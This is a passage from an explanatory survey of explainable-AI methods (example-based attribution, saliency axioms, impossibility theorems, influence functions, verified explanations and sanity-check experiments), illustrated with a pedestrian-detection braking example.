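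SimplEx can use any corpus, so a doctor can choose patients she knows even if the manufacturer keeps the training data secret. But a patient in the corpus may not have been in the training set, so the weights don't show which examples the network learned from. Even when the corpus does come from the training data, the weights measure how closely each example resembles the new case, not how much it influenced the network.

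More than one set of weights may also fit equally well. If one embedding lies exactly halfway between two others, the software can use it in place of equal parts of both without changing the result. In an example from Crabbé and colleagues, the weights can be 75% and 25% for two examples, or 50% each for the first example and the halfway one. With forty nearly identical frames of one pedestrian, an investigator could get a different list of supporting images each time she started the calculation from different weights.

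Ten clinicians gave their opinion of the Joe example. Nine agreed that it was important to know which features made two patients more or less similar. Four thought clinicians should be able to choose the corpus, and five disagreed. The study did not test whether the display helped them notice a wrong prediction.

### Matching regions and concepts

An engineer may also want to know which part of the new image corresponds to which part of a training image. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) draws two heatmaps for each retrieved example. For a handwritten digit that the network mistook for a 3, one heatmap marks the relevant pixels in the training image, and the other marks the pixels in the test image that are relevant to that example. In the braking example, the two heatmaps could link the shadow in the new frame to a shadow in a training frame.

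The newest work applies the idea to vision-language models. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, present a method called MOSAIC, which isn't a direct successor to SimplEx but also connects a prediction to parts of other examples. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the model's internal description of each word and image patch as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for a recognisable concept. MOSAIC then divides the influence of a training example among the concepts in it:

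$$A_{tj} = -\,r_{tj}\, \frac{\partial P}{\partial r_{tj}}$$

Here *r<sub>tj</sub>* is the strength of concept *j* at position *t* in the training example, and *P* is the product of the two examples' gradients with an approximate inverse Hessian between them, as in the influence function. Adding up the values for a phrase or an image region gives its share of the influence. The formula is gradient times input, applied to concepts instead of pixels, so it can give misleading totals when two concepts have an effect only together.

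Yao and colleagues tested MOSAIC on two models, using image captions, chest X-rays and questions about photographs. In one of the photograph tests, the average share of the image where a concept was active fell from 69% to 12%, which makes the maps easier to interpret. In another, removing the 256 concepts with the highest influence changed 38.3% of the answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active concepts. In the most extreme case, removing the image from the input nearly reversed the ranking of training examples (rank correlation −0.80).

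MOSAIC trains its dictionary to match each phrase with the region that receives the most attention from the model. Yao and colleagues don't treat attention as an explanation, but a wrong match could still link a phrase in an X-ray report to the wrong part of the lung. Removing a concept also tests only whether the answer depends on it. The model could have learned that concept from training examples other than those MOSAIC ranks highest.

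## What mathematics says these displays can establish

A strange saliency map may come from a fault in the method or from odd behaviour in the network. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish these causes from each other or from the effects of feeding the network unnatural images. They therefore wrote down *axioms*, properties that any attribution method should have, and chose integrated gradients as a method that satisfies all of them.

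### The axioms and what they leave open

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the change in score between baseline and input |
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution |
| Dummy | If the score never depends on a feature, that feature gets 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions |
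| Linearity | If a score is a weighted sum of two other networks' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the score, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal attributions |

Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. A method could satisfy it by assigning the man on the road's whole score of 0.89 to the top left pixel. The dummy axiom rules this out if the network ignores that pixel, because it requires an attribution of 0 for any feature the network ignores. But an attribution of 0 doesn't prove that the network ignores a feature. Let *x* be the darkness of a shadow, from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the image, and let the score be 4*x*(1 − *x*). The score is 1 for a half-dark shadow but 0 in both the baseline and the image, so a complete method gives the shadow an attribution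 of 0, even though the score depends only on the shadow.

A non-zero attribution doesn't prove that a feature predicts the label either. Suppose haze adds 0.2 to every pixel, so a pixel on a pedestrian has a value of 0.7 and a pixel of sky beside him has a value of 0.2. A network could reasonably subtract the sky pixel from the pedestrian pixel to remove the haze. With a baseline of zero, the sky pixel then gets an attribution of −0.2, although its brightness is unrelated to whether a pedestrian is present. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP among the methods that give importance to suppressors. The attribution map correctly shows that the network uses the sky here, but a developer could easily mistake the sky for a shortcut.

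Implementation invariance applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, not just on the training data. If every person in the training images has a shadow, a network that detects people and one that detects shadows give the same output on all of those images. Their attributions are completely different, and both are correct. This may partly explain why, in *Signal or noise?*, maps for heart-trace networks that differed only in their random seed had an average correlation of 0.52, even though all the networks performed well.

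The axioms also don't single out one method. Among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients preserves symmetry. But *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that averages over several paths can preserve it too, and Shapley values are such an average. Symmetry can't settle the two methods' earlier disagreement about the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, because the inputs have different values. Several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, which Sarpong and Commey count in its favour, but they note that each proof fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance.

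### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for some questions about how a model behaves, attributions from any complete and linear method can be no more useful than random guessing. Such methods include integrated gradients and SHAP.

The argument requires a class of models rich enough that a model can change its behaviour near the input and compensate elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. It also requires a baseline outside the region that the question is about.

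A single feature is enough to show why. Let *x* be the brightness of the man's coat, 0 in a black baseline and 1 in the image, and compare two networks:

$$f_A(x) = 0.6x^2, \qquad f_B(x) = 2.4x - 1.8x^2$$

Networks A and B both give 0 for the baseline and 0.6 for the image, so every complete method assigns 0.6 to the coat in both. If the coat is slightly brighter, at 1.1, network A's score rises to 0.73 and network B's falls to 0.46.

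A developer who knows only the attribution can't tell whether she has network A or B. If she answers "the score would rise" with probability *p*, she is right about A with probability *p* and right about B with probability 1 − *p*. These two probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin.

With many pixels, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, but linearity extends the problem to single pixels. If a score is a sum of separate terms, one per pixel, integrated gradients and SHAP give each pixel the change in its own term. Anyone can then build a pair like A and B for any pixel the developer asks about.

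The plain gradient gives her the right answer, since the slope at *x* = 1 is +1.2 for A and −1.2 for B. The theorem doesn't cover it because it isn't complete. But it would mislead her about what a black coat would do to network B's score. The negative slope suggests that a darker coat would raise the score, but a fully black one lowers it to 0.

The theorem proves that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common among trained networks. A manufacturer could argue that its network behaves more like A than like B, but it would need evidence other than the map, because the map is the same for both.

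Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the score stays above the braking threshold when the coat's brightness varies by up to 10%. She can draw 300 brightness values at random from that range and run the network on each. If the score never falls below the threshold, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes would cause a miss, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. This takes no more forward passes than integrated gradients may need for one saliency map. The result applies only to the kind of change she tested, but a saliency map can still help her decide what to test.

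### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what the user already knew. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what is known about it. Seeing the output for an input *x*<sub>0</sub> leaves only the functions that give the same output there. Seeing the explanation leaves only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if it makes the remaining set less complex:

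$$\text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < \text{Rad}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

"Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions" calls an explanation informative if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set of functions the model could be computing. Rademacher complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. Gradients fail this test if the user knows only that the model's function is differentiable. SHAP fails it if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, with no limit on its depth.

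A gradient of 1.2 for a feature suggests that increasing the feature by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.12. But an unrestricted function can bend away immediately after the point where the software measured the gradient. If the user knows that the curvature never exceeds 4, the error is at most ½ × 4 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.02, so the score must rise by between 0.10 and 0.14. If the curvature could be as high as 1,000, the error could be 5, so the gradient places no limit on how much a score between 0 and 1 could change.

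Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative for functions with small slopes and curvature, and that SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. Alternatively, the developer can show that an explanation stays valid throughout a region around the input. Their proofs cover tabular data, and they leave images to future work. In practice, this would mean that a supplier who provides a saliency map should also provide a bound on how quickly the network's behaviour can change.

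### Why correct methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, worked out the account mentioned earlier, in which eight common methods approximate the network near one input. It explains why two of them can give different maps without either being wrong. Each finds the simple model *g*, usually linear, that best imitates the network *f* on altered copies of the input:

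$$g^* = \underset{g}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here *ξ* is the random alteration and *ℓ* measures how badly *g* imitates *f*. The altered copies of the input form its *neighbourhood*. For LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, these are copies with some features switched off; for SmoothGrad, copies with added noise; and for integrated gradients, faded versions of the input.

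The function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises with slope 1 up to *x* = 1 and then stays flat, shows how much this matters. At *x* = 2 with a baseline of 0, the methods average its slope over different neighbourhoods:

| Method | Neighbourhood | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Immediately around 2 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 1 | Mostly between 0 and 4 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 2 | Mostly between −2 and 6 | 0.31 |
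| Integrated gradients | Evenly between 0 and 2 | 0.50 |

All four numbers are correct, but no single straight line could replace them, because every line is off by at least 0.25 somewhere between 0 and 2. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a *no free lunch theorem*. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any model of the same simple type can achieve. The theorem imposes no limit if the network is itself of that simple type, because one explanation can then fit everywhere.

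No method is therefore best in general, and the choice depends on what the developer wants to know. If she wants to know how the network reacts to a slightly fainter shadow, she needs a small neighbourhood. If she wants to know what happens without any shadow, she needs a neighbourhood that includes images without it.

This doesn't explain every disagreement. Grad-CAM isn't one of the eight methods and doesn't fit the framework, so a conflict between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients needs another explanation. *g* can also fit the network poorly. Han and colleagues recommend the ordinary precaution of checking *g* on altered inputs that the software didn't use to fit it. As far as they know, LIME software skips this step, so its formula may match the network on little beyond the few random altered inputs used to fit it.

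### What influence functions estimate

Attribution to training examples relies on the same techniques of perturbation, gradients and linear approximation, as Zhang and colleagues point out. It also has the same problem of approximating something other than what the user has in mind. Most users take an influence score as an estimate of leave-one-out retraining, i.e. what would happen if the developer trained the network again without one example. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identify five reasons why the two differ:

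- Retraining starts from scratch, but influence functions describe a small movement away from the finished network. A neural network has many good solutions, and the two can end up at different ones.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to their current values.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Much of the change after retraining can then come from training for longer, not from the missing example.
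- The influence function replaces a curve with a straight line.
- Software only approximates the inverse Hessian.

In all the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, the different starting point, the damping and the early stop caused most of the discrepancy. The straight line and the numerical approximation contributed much less. They conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF):

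$$\underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big) - \frac{1}{N}\,\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the outputs for the training examples close to those of the finished network, with *D* measuring the difference. The second favors a higher loss on the example *z*. The third keeps the parameters close to their trained values *θ̂*. The PBRF therefore describes what happens if the developer makes the finished network worse at one example while changing its other outputs and its parameters as little as possible.

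To compare the two questions, Bae and colleagues trained several networks on a tenth of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They removed 20 randomly chosen examples one at a time and measured the change in test loss. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the influence estimates.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Training on from the finished network | PBRF |
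|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The difference between the first and last columns is too large and consistent to be due to chance, though with only 20 examples chance can shift a correlation by 0.2 or more. For logistic regression, by contrast, influence functions matched retraining well. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) to interpret influence scores for language models, which developers also rarely train to a minimum of the loss.

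Bae and colleagues consider the PBRF good enough for finding influential or wrongly labelled examples, but it is less useful for an investigator. Suppose the only training frame with a wheelchair user has a high influence score for a correct detection in a new image. The score supports the claim that the finished network would do worse on that image if it were made to forget the frame, but the investigator would have to retrain the network without the frame to find out whether it would have missed the person.

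### Influence as a distribution

Because training is partly random, even retraining doesn't give a single value for an example's influence. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all change noticeably when the data are shuffled differently. In one comparison, the first example of a class scored high if it appeared early in training and much lower if it appeared later.

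Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible networks. The influence of an example is then the difference between two distributions of scores, one with the example in the training set and one without it:

$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(P_{\text{with } z}\ \Vert\ P_{\text{without } z}\big)$$

The developer has to choose *Δ*. It could be the difference between the averages, the increase in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

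The choice of influence measure can determine whether a dangerous dependence is visible. Suppose that with the wheelchair frame in the training data, every training run gives a test image a score of 0.80. Without it, half the runs give 0.60 and half give 1.00. The average is still 0.80, so the frame has no influence as measured by the change in average score. But the variance rises from 0 to 0.04, and the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions is 0.20. If the car brakes only when the score is above 0.70, removing the frame means that half the training runs produce a network that misses the person.

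Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression task, where the example that most changed the average was different from the one that most changed the distribution. Removing the example that most changed the distribution shifted the average only modestly but made the outputs much more uncertain. They also used their method to find handwritten digits predicted to affect the variance a great deal but the average very little, and retraining confirmed this.

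Their work also partly explains why influence functions succeed in deep learning. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a sufficiently long training run, even if the loss isn't bowl-shaped. *f-INE* statistically tests whether the distributions with and without an example differ by more than training randomness would explain.

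### Explanations with a proof

Some researchers have responded to these limits by making narrower claims that software can prove. Instead of scoring every feature, they look for a set *S* of features that guarantees the output. For a pedestrian score and a threshold *t*, the guarantee is

$$\text{for all } x':\quad x'_S = x_S \ \text{ and }\ |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for } i \notin S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x') \ge t$$

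The score stays above *t* as long as the pixels in *S* keep their values, however the other pixels vary within the range *ε*. Researchers call *S* an *abductive explanation*, and usually also require it to be *minimal*, meaning that dropping any feature would break the guarantee. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also describe *optimal robust explanations*, which minimise a quantity the user chooses, such as the number of features.

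A set like this can differ from the top of a list of attributions. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a classifier with three features that can each be 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if

$$0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \ge 0.5$$

The first feature has by far the largest weight, and when all three features are 1, removing it changes the output. But it can't guarantee the output alone, because its weight of 0.4 is below the threshold. The first and second features together guarantee it, and so do the first and third. The output therefore has two minimal explanations, and neither is more correct than the other.

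Software can find such a set by trying to free one feature at a time. Each time, it runs a *verifier*, a program that proves statements about networks, to check whether any permitted change to the free features could alter the output. If so, the software fixes the feature again; otherwise the feature stays free. In the example, the software can free the third feature but then can't free either of the others, so the explanation consists of the first and second. Starting with the second feature would give the other explanation.

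The verifier takes most of the computing time. Its task is NP-complete, according to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. The paper's method reduces the work by first explaining a smaller network, simplified so that any set of input features that guarantees its output also guarantees the original's. The method then gradually adds detail to the simplified network, and the set shrinks until it is minimal.

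Verifiers can also save time by computing rough bounds. Suppose part of a network adds *x* and −*x*, where *x* can be anything from 0 to 1. The result is always 0, but a program that bounds the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1. Such a program never certifies a false guarantee, but it can fail to confirm a true one. An explanation built this way is still valid, although it may contain more pixels than necessary.

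*FAME* (2026) uses bounds of this kind and reports smaller explanations and shorter run times than VERIX+, an earlier method. It also presents the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common deep image network, on CIFAR-10, where exact methods become intractable. This is roughly the current limit of these methods, and images from a car's camera are far larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and SMIRK's has 360,960. If the software checked one pixel at a time and each check took a second, the small image would take 17 minutes and the large one just over four days. Each check would also take longer on the large image because the network is larger. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification for safety-critical uses despite the computation it requires, and a developer could reduce the number of checks by freeing whole regions instead of single pixels.

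A proof covers only the changes that the developer specified. If *ε* allows small changes in brightness, the proof does not cover a pedestrian in a different pose. A larger *ε* makes the guarantee stronger, but the set of input features may grow to include most of the image and explain very little.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out a shortcut. The network described earlier reports a pedestrian if the image contains a person or a shadow. When both are present, the person's pixels alone guarantee the output, and a developer who sees only that explanation would be reassured. But the shadow's pixels also guarantee it. To discover this, she would have to use the verifier to find a second explanation or to check whether the output could stay the same without the person.

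## Experiments in which the right answer is known

The theorems prove that misleading displays exist, but they don't show how often engineers will encounter them. Researchers can measure this in experiments where they know part of the answer in advance. If they scramble a network's parameters, a faithful map has to change. If they plant a shortcut in the training data, they know what the map should highlight. If they delete the training examples that a method ranks highest and retrain the network, the output should change. Most of these experiments were done before 2025, and later ones have reversed some of the early conclusions.

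### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output down to the input. This destroys what the network learned, so a saliency map that hardly changes can't reflect that learning. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. This network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

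The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but *guided backpropagation* failed. This variant of the plain gradient sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the layers, which produces unusually crisp pictures. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. So did the maps of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. For a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as supporting evidence.

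The crisp maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data.

Integrated gradients passed or failed depending on how the researchers compared the maps. A bird's outline remained visible after they had scrambled many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value changed little. When they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by its distance from the baseline, which leaves traces of the image in the map. A display that draws only absolute values could therefore look almost the same for a trained network and a scrambled one.

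Sarpong and Commey call these tests necessary but not sufficient. A method can pass both and still be useless for a particular task.

### Problems with the scrambling tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, warn against using the first test to rank methods. One reason is the way researchers measure similarity. A common choice is the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical. One of its two factors is

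$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here *σ<sub>A</sub>*<sup>2</sup> and *σ<sub>B</sub>*<sup>2</sup> are the variances of the two patches, *σ<sub>AB</sub>* is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If a method ignores the network and draws random noise each time, the covariance is about 0. With variances of 0.05 and *C* = 0.0009, the factor is below 0.01, so the noise gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep networks are also noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps that is unrelated to faithfulness.

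The order of scrambling causes another problem. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the same parts of the image. If they don't respond to a lake, the layers above can't use it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. If two equally large groups of units feed into a randomised unit and one group is ten times as active as the other, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more. In networks with skip connections, much of the signal bypasses the scrambled layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

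A second kind of test produced the opposite ranking. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 photographs, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with a blurred copy, and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They conclude that scrambling the parameters can show whether a map depends on them at all, but a larger change in the map doesn't mean a better method.

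The choice of images also affects the test's result. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, only the digit is worth highlighting, so the maps of a trained and an untrained network may agree because both are right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, such as an espresso next to a baboon with the label "espresso". Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for a trained one, so on these images it passed the test it had failed in 2018. The evidence is a sample of maps that the researchers judged by eye, but it is enough to show that the earlier failure did not hold for every task.

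Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first was to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, which removed some of the advantage of noisy methods. On one network, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. The second was to drop the comparison of two maps and measure how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

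$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The *entropy* *ξ* measures how widely the attribution values spread over a set of bins, in both the original map *e* and the map *ê* of the scrambled network. If the values fill two bins equally before scrambling and four afterwards, the entropy doubles and *q* is 1. Pure noise has the same entropy before and after scrambling, so its *q* is 0 and it no longer gets the best score. None of the ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and data, and none of the maps became as disordered as random noise.

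Recent papers still run the scrambling test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists versions that scramble single layers, all layers, or successive layers from either end. *Playing the network backward* (2026) scrambles every layer and deliberately leaves out SSIM. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) scrambles only the last three layers of a network and finds that the maps of SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, hardly change (rank correlation about 1.00). Binder and colleagues explain why such maps should keep some resemblance, but not why they should stay practically identical.

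*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the result still depends on the similarity measure. After scrambling, this vision transformer's built-in map had a *cosine similarity* of 0.963 with the original, which suggests almost no change, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For instance, the maps (10, 11, 9, 10) and (10, 9, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the patches in opposite order.

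A developer can run the test on her own network without retraining it. The result applies to the method and network together, so *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) tests combinations of the two. The measure should match how people will read the map. If they will look mainly at the hottest region, the overlap of the top pixels is more informative than cosine similarity.

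### Planting a shortcut

A map that depends on the parameters may still fail to reveal a fault. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. The networks for the hand X-rays had to sort patients into five age groups. The researchers marked the training images of one group with a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and trained a separate network for each kind of mark.

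They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They added the mark to images that the network had assigned to other groups, and counted how often its answer switched to the marked group. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if its answer switched more than 85% of the time. It counted as clean if none of the three marks changed its answer in more than 10% of cases.

The table gives SSIM scores for the hand X-rays. The paper treats scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The first three columns compare each map with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. The last column compares the maps of a faulty and a clean network on images without a tag.

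| Method | Faulty network, tag visible | Clean network, tag visible | Faulty network, background blurred | Faulty against clean network, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the network ignored it. The difference between the first two columns therefore matters more to a developer than the first column alone. This difference is 0.21 for integrated gradients and 0.20 for guided backpropagation, but only 0.09 for the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation has the highest score for the faulty network partly because it highlights tags whether or not the network uses them. A developer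 who finds a highlighted tag should erase it and run the network again before concluding that the network relies on it.

The stripes gave similar results to the tag, but the maps largely missed the blur. A table in the appendix gives much higher values for blur on the same X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, so the blur figures are less certain than those for the tag. Still, a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues also found that feature attributions don't reveal shortcuts that are hard to see. A map can show which part of an image affects a network's output, but not that the network is responding to sharpness there. Maps would have the same limitation for a braking network that relied on the slight blur of moving objects.

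The last column represents a developer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. For guided backpropagation this follows from the table, because the faulty and the clean network have similar maps. The other methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two networks. But a developer normally has no clean network for comparison, and even with one she would need to know which differences point to a fault, because maps can also differ between two sound networks that started from different random numbers.

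The researchers also tested influence functions. Because these estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, they computed them for a simpler model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87, and the results apply to the original network only as far as the models agree. When the test image contained the shortcut, more of the top training images contained it too, but when it didn't, the rankings gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong. Representer points and TracIn produced similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.88 and 0.76, so using either instead would probably not have helped much.

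For both displays, the choice of test images determined the result. A developer who suspects that her network relies on shadows has to explain its pedestrian score on images that contain shadows. Without a suspicion, she can't know which images to choose. The sheep without a red square was an exception, because the missing square caused an error and every retrieved sheep had one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal a shortcut even when nobody suspects it. It proposes a measure that applies to both saliency maps and retrieved examples. Even if the measure detects a difference between two networks, a person who sees one map at a time may not notice it.

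### Removing the pixels that a map ranks highest

Removal tests don't need a planted shortcut. Software deletes parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and runs the network after each deletion. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly. Suppose the man on the road starts with a score of 0.91, and deleting three regions one at a time gives 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10 in map A's order, but 0.85, 0.60 and 0.10 in map B's order. The average of the four scores is 0.43 for A and 0.62 for B, so A did better. For an *insertion curve*, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, software starts with a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so the score should rise quickly.

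Each deletion also makes the image less natural, which can lower the score by itself, as with occlusion. Blurring a region looks less strange than filling it with grey but leaves more of the content in place. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that different replacements give different results. The test can also favour methods that work the same way. For example, covering regions with grey squares gives an advantage to occlusion maps, which are made the same way.

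A good removal score also doesn't guarantee that a map depends strongly on the trained parameters. In *qZACH-ViT*, RISE and a form of attention rollout did well in removal tests, but their maps from before and after the parameters were scrambled had a cosine similarity close to 1. Their rankings of the patches did deteriorate, so the evidence is mixed, and the paper treats their removal scores with caution.

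In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network to deal with the unnatural images. Their test, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked pixels from all training and test images, trains a new network on what remains and measures how far its accuracy falls. Since the new network is trained on images with deleted pixels, the deletions no longer make the test images unlike its training data.

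But retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose a network detects people and ignores their shadows, and its maps correctly highlight the people. After ROAR deletes every person, the new network can learn to detect shadows instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct maps score badly. The deletion itself can also reveal the label. If a map follows a person's outline, deleting those pixels leaves a grey hole in the shape of a person, which the new network can learn to recognise. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the altered images still contain. An assessor who wants to know about the original network needs a test without retraining, even though that test uses unnatural images.

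In tables of data, it is easier to change a feature without producing an impossible input. Mothilal and colleagues tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were necessary or sufficient for the output. A feature was necessary if changing it alone could change the output, and sufficient if the output stayed the same when everything else changed. In the earlier example with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the first feature is necessary but only partly sufficient, because it preserves the output in three of four cases when the other two vary freely.

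On data about incomes and loans, the top features were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's output. In two of the three data sets, changing the features outside the top three produced more ways to reverse the output than changing any one of the top three. The same study examined a model with more than 200 features that predicts whether a patient will be admitted to hospital. LIME gave the most importance to the patient's main complaint, and SHAP to demographic features. A hospital that checked the model with only one of these methods could miss features that the other would flag.

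### Small changes to the input

A stability test changes the input so slightly that the output stays the same, and checks whether the saliency map stays the same too. This matters to an investigator if, for example, the car stored only a compressed copy of the camera image.

One version has an exact right answer. Suppose a camera adds 0.1 to the brightness of every pixel, and an engineer adjusts a constant in the first layer to cancel this. The old and new systems then give the same output for every scene. As *Unifying VXAI* explains, any change in the explanation is unwanted, because the model's behaviour has not changed. Take a single pixel with a value of 0.5 and the network *f*(*x*) = 2*x*. After the change, the pixel is 0.6, the network is 2*x* − 0.2, and the output is still 1:

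| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline raised to 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Integrated gradients fails only if the engineer forgets to adjust the baseline. A value of 0 no longer means black for this camera.

In other cases, the map should change even though the output does not. Suppose a network returns the larger of two numbers, one for a person and one for a shadow. At (1.00, 0.99) the person determines the output, and at (0.99, 1.00) the shadow does, but the output is 1.00 both times. The plain gradient and integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) switch all the credit from the person to the shadow. The person's Shapley value only falls from 0.505 to 0.495. An unstable gradient can be faithful here, because the network's behaviour does change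 between the two inputs. Shapley values would probably still be more useful to a viewer, because they show that the person and the shadow were almost equally important.

People can also exploit instability on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies, by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues, that manipulated saliency maps. An assessor who receives maps from a supplier should therefore recompute some of them from the original images. Stability alone is not enough, because a method that produces the same map for every input is perfectly stable but would fail the scrambling test.

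### Outlines drawn by experts

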